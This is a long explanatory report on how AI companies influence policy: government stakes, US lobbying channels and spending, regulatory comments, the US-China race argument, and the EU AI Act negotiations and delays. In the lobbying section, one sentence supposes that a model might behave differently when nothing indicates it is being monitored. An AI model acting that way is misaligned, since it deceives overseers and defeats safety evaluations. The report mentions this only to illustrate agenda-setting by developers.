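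Congress has not clearly authorised most of the American stakes. Roytburg found that only one of the agencies involved, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear legal authority to own shares, and Congress designed that authority for projects abroad. Intel warned investors that a court might void its deal. A defence bill pending in August 2026 would authorise the Pentagon to buy stakes within certain limits. Lincicome instead wants Congress to order the government to sell its stakes. A law that permits stakes could do more for safety if it also barred regulators from considering the value of the government's shares. A court could then strike down a decision that relied on that value.

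None of this works unless the public can see what the government owns. There is no complete official list, and private companies in the portfolio file no public accounts. The fund that rescued American banks in 2008 had its own inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't learning what the banks did with the money. For AI stakes, the government should also publish a record of contacts between the officials who manage the shares and those who write the rules.

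Officials' personal investments need the same treatment. After the Wirecard scandal, Germany restricted share trading by BaFin's staff, some of whom had traded Wirecard shares. American law makes it a crime for most federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own investments, but it exempts the president. Trump had between $13 million and $62 million in NVIDIA stock at the end of August 2026, according to an estimate in Truthout's *Huang Claims He Wasn’t Aware Trump Had Tens of Millions Invested*. The White House says he doesn't manage his investments, but he would still gain if NVIDIA's shares rose, and moving the government's stake into an independent fund wouldn't change that.

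## How do AI companies lobby, and how much do they spend?

AI companies pay people to talk to officials, so even a government that owns no shares in a company often hears from it. In the third quarter of 2026, NVIDIA, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying than in any earlier quarter. Meta spent more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined, though it also lobbies on many issues besides AI. These comparisons are based on disclosure forms that American law requires, which don't cover several of the ways companies influence AI policy.

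### The channels, and what the public can see

Registered lobbying is the easiest channel to follow. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report every quarter what it spent on lobbying, which bills and issues it raised, which agencies or houses of Congress it contacted, and who did the lobbying. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its analysis *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Thirty-one of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

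A company doesn't have to report which official it met or what it asked for. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying doesn't have to register, so a chief executive who has dinner with the president probably won't appear on any disclosure form. Consultants who only give advice don't have to register either. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its messaging. Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the public doesn't know the fee.

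Trade associations file their own lobbying reports. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The public can see the total, but usually not how much each member paid or which members supported a particular position. An association can therefore oppose a popular bill without any company having to oppose it publicly.

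Lobbyists also give congressional staff briefing papers, definitions and even draft bills, as cainhillier describes in *Capitol Hill Climbing*. A quarterly lobbying report may name the bill, but it won't include the wording the lobbyist suggested. A small change in wording can determine which models a law covers. A law that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would apply to Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶, but a threshold of 10²⁷ would exempt it. The higher threshold might be better, since a company's engineers may know more than a senator's staff about the scale at which models become dangerous. But outsiders can't judge the company's advice without seeing it.

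No lobbying form covers the money that companies give to universities and think tanks, and American think tanks don't have to publish their donors' names. A company can pay for a study that a think tank then presents to Congress as independent work. Companies can also influence research without asking for anything, because university laboratories need computing power and data that AI companies own, and a researcher may avoid a project that would annoy a supplier.

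Former officials know how an agency or committee makes its decisions, and their old colleagues will talk to them. Dan Greenwood, who worked in the White House's legislative affairs office during Trump's first term, now heads the defence practice at BGR Group. According to Bloomberg Government, BGR's clients include NVIDIA and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Registered lobbyists must list the senior government jobs they held in the previous twenty years. But a company can hire a former official for a job that doesn't count as lobbying. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025.

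Such moves between government and industry are known as the revolving door. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes it as one way AI companies have benefited from close relations with policymakers. But governments also need people from the industry. Britain's AI Security Institute would be much less useful if it could not recruit from OpenAI and DeepMind.

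### Which channels worry the experts?

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines lobbying as regulatory capture only when industry influence leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. A good law that companies wanted is therefore not capture, nor is a bad law that no company asked for.

They listed 15 ways an industry can influence policy, then interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society. The table gives the six channels the experts named most often.

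| Channel | Experts who named it, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations try to persuade officials directly |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence what researchers study, or promote particular researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials learn about their technology |
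| Status | 7 | Officials give more weight to people they look up to |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists or what they publish |

If developers persuade a government to measure safety by how often a model refuses dangerous requests, officials may collect years of refusal rates without asking whether the model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. The developers would then have influenced later rules without lobbying on them. This is agenda-setting, which more experts named than any other channel of influence, but no disclosure form would record it.

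The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. They were less concerned about the older idea of capture, in which established firms seek strict rules to keep out newcomers. These counts show only how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works, and with 17 interviews the difference between ten and nine is not meaningful. The researchers also interviewed nobody from the companies. Company staff might have said that officials ignore most of what they are told.

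*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, collected 249 instances of capture. It most often found them alongside claims that regulation stifles innovation and claims about red tape and the national interest. The collection shows that these methods of capture exist, but it can't show how often companies tried them and failed.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite written comments and consider them before it decides. Anyone can comment, and most agencies publish the comments they receive, so the public can check whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that only the companies can produce.

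In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They removed very short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns, and extra attachments, which cut the total from 13,698 to 2,664. An AI model then extracted the sources each comment cited. In a test on comments the researchers had labelled by hand, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their type.

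The researchers found that, among comments of equal length, a typical business comment cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university and about nine for a civil society group. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations. Someone who read only the companies' own comments would therefore underestimate the industry's case.

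Just over half of the 779 organisations in the study cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of these self-citations. Thirteen of those 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so the practice is not limited to industry. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

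Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone. This is a fair reading, but the number of citations is a poor measure of how persuasive a comment is. A chip maker that reveals its production costs may influence an agency more than a professor who cites thirty papers. Many of the proposals have not yet led to rules, so the researchers could not measure whether any comment changed a rule. They also call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of sources, but a group can do that and still choose only the sources that support its side.

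Companies may also put less effort into comments because some executives can call senior officials, such as the commerce secretary, directly.

### Spending by company

The table gives federal lobbying in millions of dollars, rounded to one decimal place.

| Company | All of 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
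| NVIDIA | Almost 5 | Close to 2025 levels | 1.3 | 2.2 | More than 3.4 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Just under 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). But its spending is no longer growing much. It rose from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

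The AI developers' lobbying spending is growing much faster, from a low base. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000, according to *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost six times as much and OpenAI nearly three times as much. Anthropic spent more in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026).

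NVIDIA's increase came earlier. The chip maker increased its lobbying nearly eightfold in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which relays Issue One's annual totals. Axios reported that NVIDIA's spending in the first quarter of 2026 stayed close to the previous year's level. Its spending rose by 72% between the second and third quarters.

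Alphabet's spending is harder to total because subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube file separate reports. Issue One, which includes the subsidiaries in its total, counted $16.6 million for 2025 (in Raw Story), while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $13.1 million. For 2026, Issue One counted $4.1 million in the first quarter and $5.3 million in the second, far more than any specialised AI developer spent. Google alone regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

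Totals can also differ when each company files only one report. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts third-quarter spending by NVIDIA, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting, since NVIDIA uses the tax code's definition of lobbying while Anthropic and OpenAI use the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why the same filings would produce two totals. POGO may have added reports from outside lobbying firms, whose fees the companies already include in their own figures.

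Companies that lobby the European Union declare their yearly lobbying costs in its Transparency Register. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used the register to estimate that the digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. Meta declared about €10 million, more than any other technology company. The EU and the US have different disclosure rules, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

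### What the totals mean

Companies don't have to divide their lobbying spending by issue, so none of these totals measures lobbying on AI alone. Meta's lobbyists also work on child safety, privacy and encryption, and Microsoft's on tax and software patents. Even Anthropic's filings include military procurement, which matters to the company mainly because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

Bloomberg Government tried to isolate spending on AI lobbying by searching the reports of outside lobbying firms for words such as "chatbot" and "machine learning". Clients paid those firms almost $130 million in 2025 for work that included AI. That figure counts the full amount in a report even if AI is only one of six subjects listed, but it omits spending on the companies' own staff. It also includes spending by opponents of the AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which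 wants stronger copyright protection against AI and paid its lobbyists more than $1 million.

Federal lobbying totals also leave out the much larger sums that AI companies and their investors give to super PACs, and lobbying in states such as Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic have backed opposing bills.

These amounts are tiny by the companies' own standards. The companies and trade associations in Issue One's analysis spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, or about $231,000 a day. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend about $2 billion a day on capital investments. At such a small cost, lobbying can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, so a rule that reduced its value by 1% would cost its shareholders $8.5 billion. If lobbying lowered the chance of that rule by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $8.5 million,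 more than twice what OpenAI spent on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

This arithmetic explains why companies lobby but doesn't prove that they succeed. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that reported spending can't show whether a decision changed. Disclosure forms list the issues a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. NVIDIA lobbied on export controls, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that the company won approval to sell AI chips to China and that lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from a defence bill. NVIDIA got much of what it wanted, but the administration may have had its own reasons for agreeing.

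Government action can also lead companies to lobby more. Anthropic's lobbying spending grew while the Pentagon was trying to cut it off and the Commerce Department was placing export controls on its models. Its filing for early 2026 listed "supply chain risk" and "acceptable use policy", the two subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. A company in that position would hire lobbyists even if it did not want to weaken any safety rule.

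Some lobbying might make safety work easier. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models and on antitrust protection for companies that share information. Such protection could reduce the legal risk that discourages developers from warning one another about dangerous models. It could also protect agreements that have little to do with safety, so its value would depend on the wording.

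### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

AI companies and their allies often argue against regulation by pointing to China. They say American companies lead by only a few months, and that new rules would slow them down without binding their Chinese rivals. The country that leads in AI may gain lasting military and economic power, so strict American rules could give that power to China.

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed relief from regulation in return for cooperation with the US government and warned that America's lead in AI "is not wide and is narrowing." American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy co-founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, wrote that "the AI race is America's to lose" and called for light regulation. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think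 tank, predicted that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably "win not just the AI race itself but the 21st century" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*).

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers this argument a tool for avoiding regulation. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* cites as examples campaigns against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. None of these measures would have stopped anyone from training a better model. The institute also objects that talk of a race turns AI companies into "strategic national assets" (*US-China AI Race*), a status close to that of a national champion.

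Some of the warnings have not come true. In a 2017 speech, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and surpass it by 2025. American companies still made the leading models in 2026. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* records the speech and notes that Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government.

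But an argument can be correct even if it helps the people who make it, and some supporters of the race idea had no product to sell. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it could gain lasting dominance. Some of these officials had come to the subject through research on existential risk.

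In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a different objection, that a lead which a rival can erase in months does not justify giving up safety rules. He adds that clear rules can encourage investment, and that unregulated AI makes a country less secure, for example by helping people develop biological weapons. If America and China each drop their rules out of fear of the other, both face more danger and, as with the Boeing and Airbus subsidies, neither gains an advantage.

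But Abiri's point about short leads can support the opposite conclusion. If America is only a few months ahead, even a modest delay could end that lead. Much therefore depends on how long a given rule would delay a developer.

The direct cost of most proposed rules is small. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argued in 2025 that the safety bills then under discussion would cost developers very little compared with America's advantage in chips. Suppose a law required a developer to publish a safety plan, report accidents and pay for outside tests, at a total cost of $20 million a year. The four largest American investors in AI together spend that much every fifteen minutes. Such a law seems unlikely to decide a race between two countries.

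Delaying releases could do far more harm. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the May hearing that the usual estimate had put China about seven months behind. If a law required six months of testing before every release, American customers might be using models only a month ahead of China's best. The delay wouldn't grow with each model, because a developer could train the next one while officials tested the previous one. The military could also use a model before its public release if the law allowed it.

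Since 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register many of their models with the state and pass a security assessment, which deals largely with political content. American companies therefore aren't competing against unregulated rivals, although these rules don't make Chinese AI safe in the sense that concerns American safety researchers.

The remaining argument is a good reason to avoid slow or open-ended approval procedures and to write rules that a small company can afford to follow. It is also a reason for the US government to seek an agreement with China before imposing a long pause on American developers alone. It is a weak objection to publishing safety plans, reporting accidents or protecting employees who reveal dangers, because none of these delays a model by much.

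The argument that America must beat China also supports some regulation. Alperovitch told the same hearing that compute is the most important input to winning. If he is right, limits on chip exports protect America's lead, and so do strict security rules that keep Chinese spies from copying its models. NVIDIA has opposed tighter chip limits, arguing that Chinese developers should depend on American technology instead of building their own. NVIDIA may be right, but companies that agree on the need to beat China can still disagree about which rules would help, and each tends to favour the rules that suit its business.

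## How did the wish for European champions shape the EU AI Act?

In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace the EU's planned rules for AI models with codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had asked for much the same thing. The AI Act still imposed binding duties on developers, but they are lighter than the ones the European Parliament had voted for. In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the law.

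### The rules under negotiation

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal regulated AI by its use, so software that screened job applicants would face strict duties and software that recommended films would face hardly any. General-purpose models didn't fit this approach, because their developers can't know how customers will use them.

According to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, the French government itself proposed to fill the gap in May 2022 by suggesting duties for such models. At the time, France chaired the Council, where the member governments negotiate. Mistral was founded almost a year later, in April 2023.

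In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its own version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reports. It covered every "foundation model", meaning a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have had to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts, document the model and register it. Developers of models that generate content would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal material and publish a summary of the copyrighted works they had trained on, according to Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*.

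Several governments thought this too broad. Spain, which chaired the Council in late 2023, therefore proposed light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most capable. Its draft of 7 November gave the Commission sole power to enforce some of the duties, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The draft also required "high-impact" models to undergo adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

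### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared AI models to the C programming language, which governments don't regulate even though they ban the malware that people can write with it. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the statement on his blog. Mensch also told TIME that regulating applications was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", presumably meaning rules that only large American companies could afford to follow.

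A weakness of the comparison is that a programmer who writes malware in C has to know how to do it, whereas a model may supply the knowledge. And if the law covered only applications, a start-up that built a medical product on someone else's model would be responsible for faults it could not inspect or repair.

Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, said in October 2023 that "we don't need to regulate foundational technology at all". But in the same month his company signed a more moderate statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The statement accepted tiers of duties but objected to using training compute to separate them, because the number of operations does not show how risky a model is and any fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

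The statement proposed different rules for open and closed models. All developers would document their models and test them internally. Those that published a model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Those that kept a model closed would also need outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. This would have suited European developers of open models and burdened OpenAI, but it was a serious safety proposal and much stricter on closed models than what the three governments suggested a few weeks later.

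### Cédric O and access to ministers

Mistral's best-known lobbyist was Cédric O, who was President Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. While in office he called for more regulation, even if that meant Europe and the United States had different rules. By October 2023 he advised Mistral and owned part of it, and he warned that the AI Act could "kill" the company.

In June 2023 O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives said that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Another organiser was Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture capital firm, La Famiglia, had invested in Mistral. O and Mensch also sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

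Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. It adds that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. French senators criticised the conflict of interest, but the group cites no official finding that he broke the restrictions. His change of view may have been sincere, since France had no leading AI developer to lose in 2022.

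Aleph Alpha had similar access in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Robert Habeck, the economics minister, joined the press conference for the company's 2023 funding announcement. "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much," he said. The state of Baden-Württemberg was already using Aleph Alpha's technology, and the federal digital minister hoped to do the same. German officials were buying from the company and promoting it while they negotiated the rules it would have to follow.

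The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover applications but not models, and the German government took the same position. In France, the founder of another AI start-up, Dust, wrote after a dinner with Macron that the state had announced something a week after he suggested it.

### The November paper

On 9 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models at a technical meeting of the Council. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

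Italy, France and Germany then circulated a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. For models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish a model card, a short document describing the model's capabilities, its limits and its results on tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the problem.

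The paper also rejected any separate tier for the most powerful models. An earlier idea would have applied the rules only to large developers at first, most of them American. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the governments preferred a code that covered both large and small providers. They feared that customers would trust small European developers less if the rules left them out.

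The paper mattered because the three governments needed only one ally to block the Act in the Council. Four governments can block a law there if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three represented about 47%. On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise in which the most powerful models would face only a non-binding code. Members of the Parliament objected, and after 36 hours of talks in December the negotiators agreed on binding duties.

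### What the pressure changed

The table compares the paper with the Parliament's text and the final Act.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models, with no separate tier | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" |
| Documentation | For regulators and for companies that build on the model | A published model card | For regulators on request and for companies that build on the model |
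| Risk | Every developer must assess and reduce risks | The card may include test results | Only developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft |
| Copyright | Summary of copyrighted training material | Not mentioned | Copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Not mentioned | Exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |
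| Role of codes | Minor | The main instrument | One way to show compliance with binding duties |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The governments failed to keep binding duties, fines and the separate tier out of the final Act. They had more success on ordinary models, whose developers no longer have to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Act also distinguishes between a model and the systems that companies build with it, as proposed in the paper.

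But not all of this was due to the paper. The Spanish presidency had been working on tiers before it appeared, so a smaller set of duties for ordinary models was already likely. The open-source exemption had other supporters, including Aleph Alpha and Microsoft. Microsoft's *Trilogue recommendations* (2023) asked lawmakers to exempt models that had not been deployed commercially from several of the duties in the Parliament's text. The final law is only a little weaker than the Spanish draft, but much weaker than the Parliament's text.

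This explains why observers disagree about who won. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the two start-ups, together with the large American companies, captured the process. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* says that France tried "unsuccessfully" to weaken the law. The start-ups were content. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited "significant improvements" late in the negotiations.

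The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 met this threshold in early 2024, so the extra duties for such models didn't apply to any European company at first. The website Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the threshold by May 2026. Any European champion that comes near the frontier will therefore have models that exceed it too.

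DeepSeek's V3 supports Aleph Alpha's objection that compute is a poor measure of risk. Its reported chip-hours imply about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, less than half the threshold, yet DeepSeek built R1, a near-frontier model, on it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, but only if officials notice the model first.

### Who wrote the code of practice, and who signed it?

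The Act states model developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to fulfil them. A developer may refuse to sign the code, but must then show another way that it complies with the Act. Companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Independent experts drafted the code and took comments from about a thousand participants. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that this access gave large technology companies an advantage over everyone else. It also quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The next draft, in March 2025, made it optional to assess some risks, including those to fundamental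 rights. Meyer (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act worried that the EU was giving in to American companies and the Trump administration. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025), the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

Some special access for developers is hard to avoid, because they know which tests are possible and how long they take. That access didn't get companies everything they wanted. When the Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late, its safety chapter still called for developers of the most advanced models to plan how to handle serious risks. Meta refused to sign, complaining of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

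Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show separately that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The European Commission's list also includes Anthropic, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### The campaign for a delay

A week before the code appeared, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They wrote as the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. General Catalyst had by then merged with La Famiglia, the firm of Fürstenberg, one of the organisers of the 2023 letter.

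A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed a package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone part of the Act. The EU published the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 24 July 2026, nine days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
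| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply, as the original Act allowed. The omnibus also weakened companies' duty to train staff in AI, so they now only have to support such training. It largely moved machinery out of the Act and into the separate machinery safety law. But it added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

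Some lobbyists had wanted much more. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the EU to suspend the whole framework, including the model rules, until at least August 2028. The omnibus gave more time to Mistral's customers, such as banks that use its models for credit scoring, but did not delay Mistral's own duties as a model developer.

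### Why did the rules change?

Lobbying by national champions best explains the events of 2023. The French government had proposed rules for models before Mistral existed and opposed them afterwards, and the French and German governments both repeated the companies' argument for regulating uses of AI rather than models. The paper nearly succeeded, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that France "almost sank" the Act. But ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and made AI seem far more important to the economy, so ministers might have become more protective even without lobbying.

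American companies wanted lighter rules too. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, and later put the share with corporate interests at 78%. It also cites journalist Luca Bertuzzi's report that many people involved in the negotiations saw the American companies' lobbying fade towards the end, when Mistral was making their case for them. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating its partnership with Microsoft at the same time. This shows that a government can help foreign giants while believing it is protecting a domestic company from them. It does not show that Microsoft directed the lobbying, because Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

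American pressure explains the omnibus less well. Delaying the duties on general-purpose models would have been the obvious concession to Washington or Silicon Valley, since American companies make most of the leading models, but the EU kept those duties on schedule. American objections may have had more effect on the code of practice, though the drafts alone can't show whether the experts gave way to pressure or accepted a good argument.

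The omnibus itself attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. This explanation fits the EU's choice of which duties to postpone. The postponed duties relied on standards that were not ready, such as those that tell a company how to prove that its recruitment software is accurate enough. The duties of model developers, who already had the code of practice, went ahead. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) had foreseen the problem and asked for a 48-month transition so that standards would be available. Starting when the Act came into force in August 2024, that transition would have ended in August 2028, the new date for AI in regulated products.

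The standards were late, but lobbying may also have influenced the proposal to delay the deadline. The EU could have kept the deadline and told regulators to be lenient until the standards arrived. The companies' campaign probably made it easier to propose a formal delay instead.

Worry about growth was real, but the expected gains were small. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* cites the Commission's forecast that the changes would save up to €5 billion by 2029. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.01% of the EU's GDP a year. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study based on interviews with companies, found that the AI Act's overlap with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, was a bigger obstacle for them than the Act itself. A delay does not change that overlap.

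### Are the rules workable for small firms?

The best defence of the changes is that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Mistral had 22 employees when it was lobbying in 2023. If complying with the Parliament's proposed duties had required three full-time staff, that would have been 14% of Mistral's workforce but a negligible share of Microsoft's. Habeck made this argument about Aleph Alpha, but it is as much about protecting competition as about supporting champions, because it applies equally to start-ups unknown to ministers.

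The final Act deals with the problem quite well. At the £2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about £14 million. A company that can pay that can probably also pay for safety tests, so the threshold is a reasonable guide to who can afford the extra duties, even if it is a poor guide to danger. Smaller developers mostly have to document their work, and those that publish open-source models are exempt from much of that.

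The three governments' own paper would have done less for small firms in this respect, because it rejected separate treatment for the most powerful models. It would have kept costs low for all firms, including OpenAI and Google, by imposing few requirements.

The omnibus helps growing companies more directly. The original Act made some allowances for small and medium-sized firms, normally those with fewer than 250 employees. The omnibus extends several of these to firms with fewer than 750, so a start-up does not face the rules for a large corporation as soon as it hires its 250th employee. This relief depends on a company's size, not on its nationality or political connections, and it leaves the safety duties on the most powerful models in place.

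## What have lobbying and election spending changed in American AI law?

AI companies and their investors have helped weaken safety laws in California and New York. But by December 2026 they had not won what many of them wanted most, a federal law that overrides state AI rules. Their election spending also did badly in several close races. Company money is one explanation for these outcomes, but other factors explain some of them better.

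### How much does lobbying usually change?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues, is the broadest study of American lobbying. They followed 98 issues being lobbied in Washington, each for up to four years, and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other, partly because both sides often included rich groups. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so a powerful industry may have little left to ask for.

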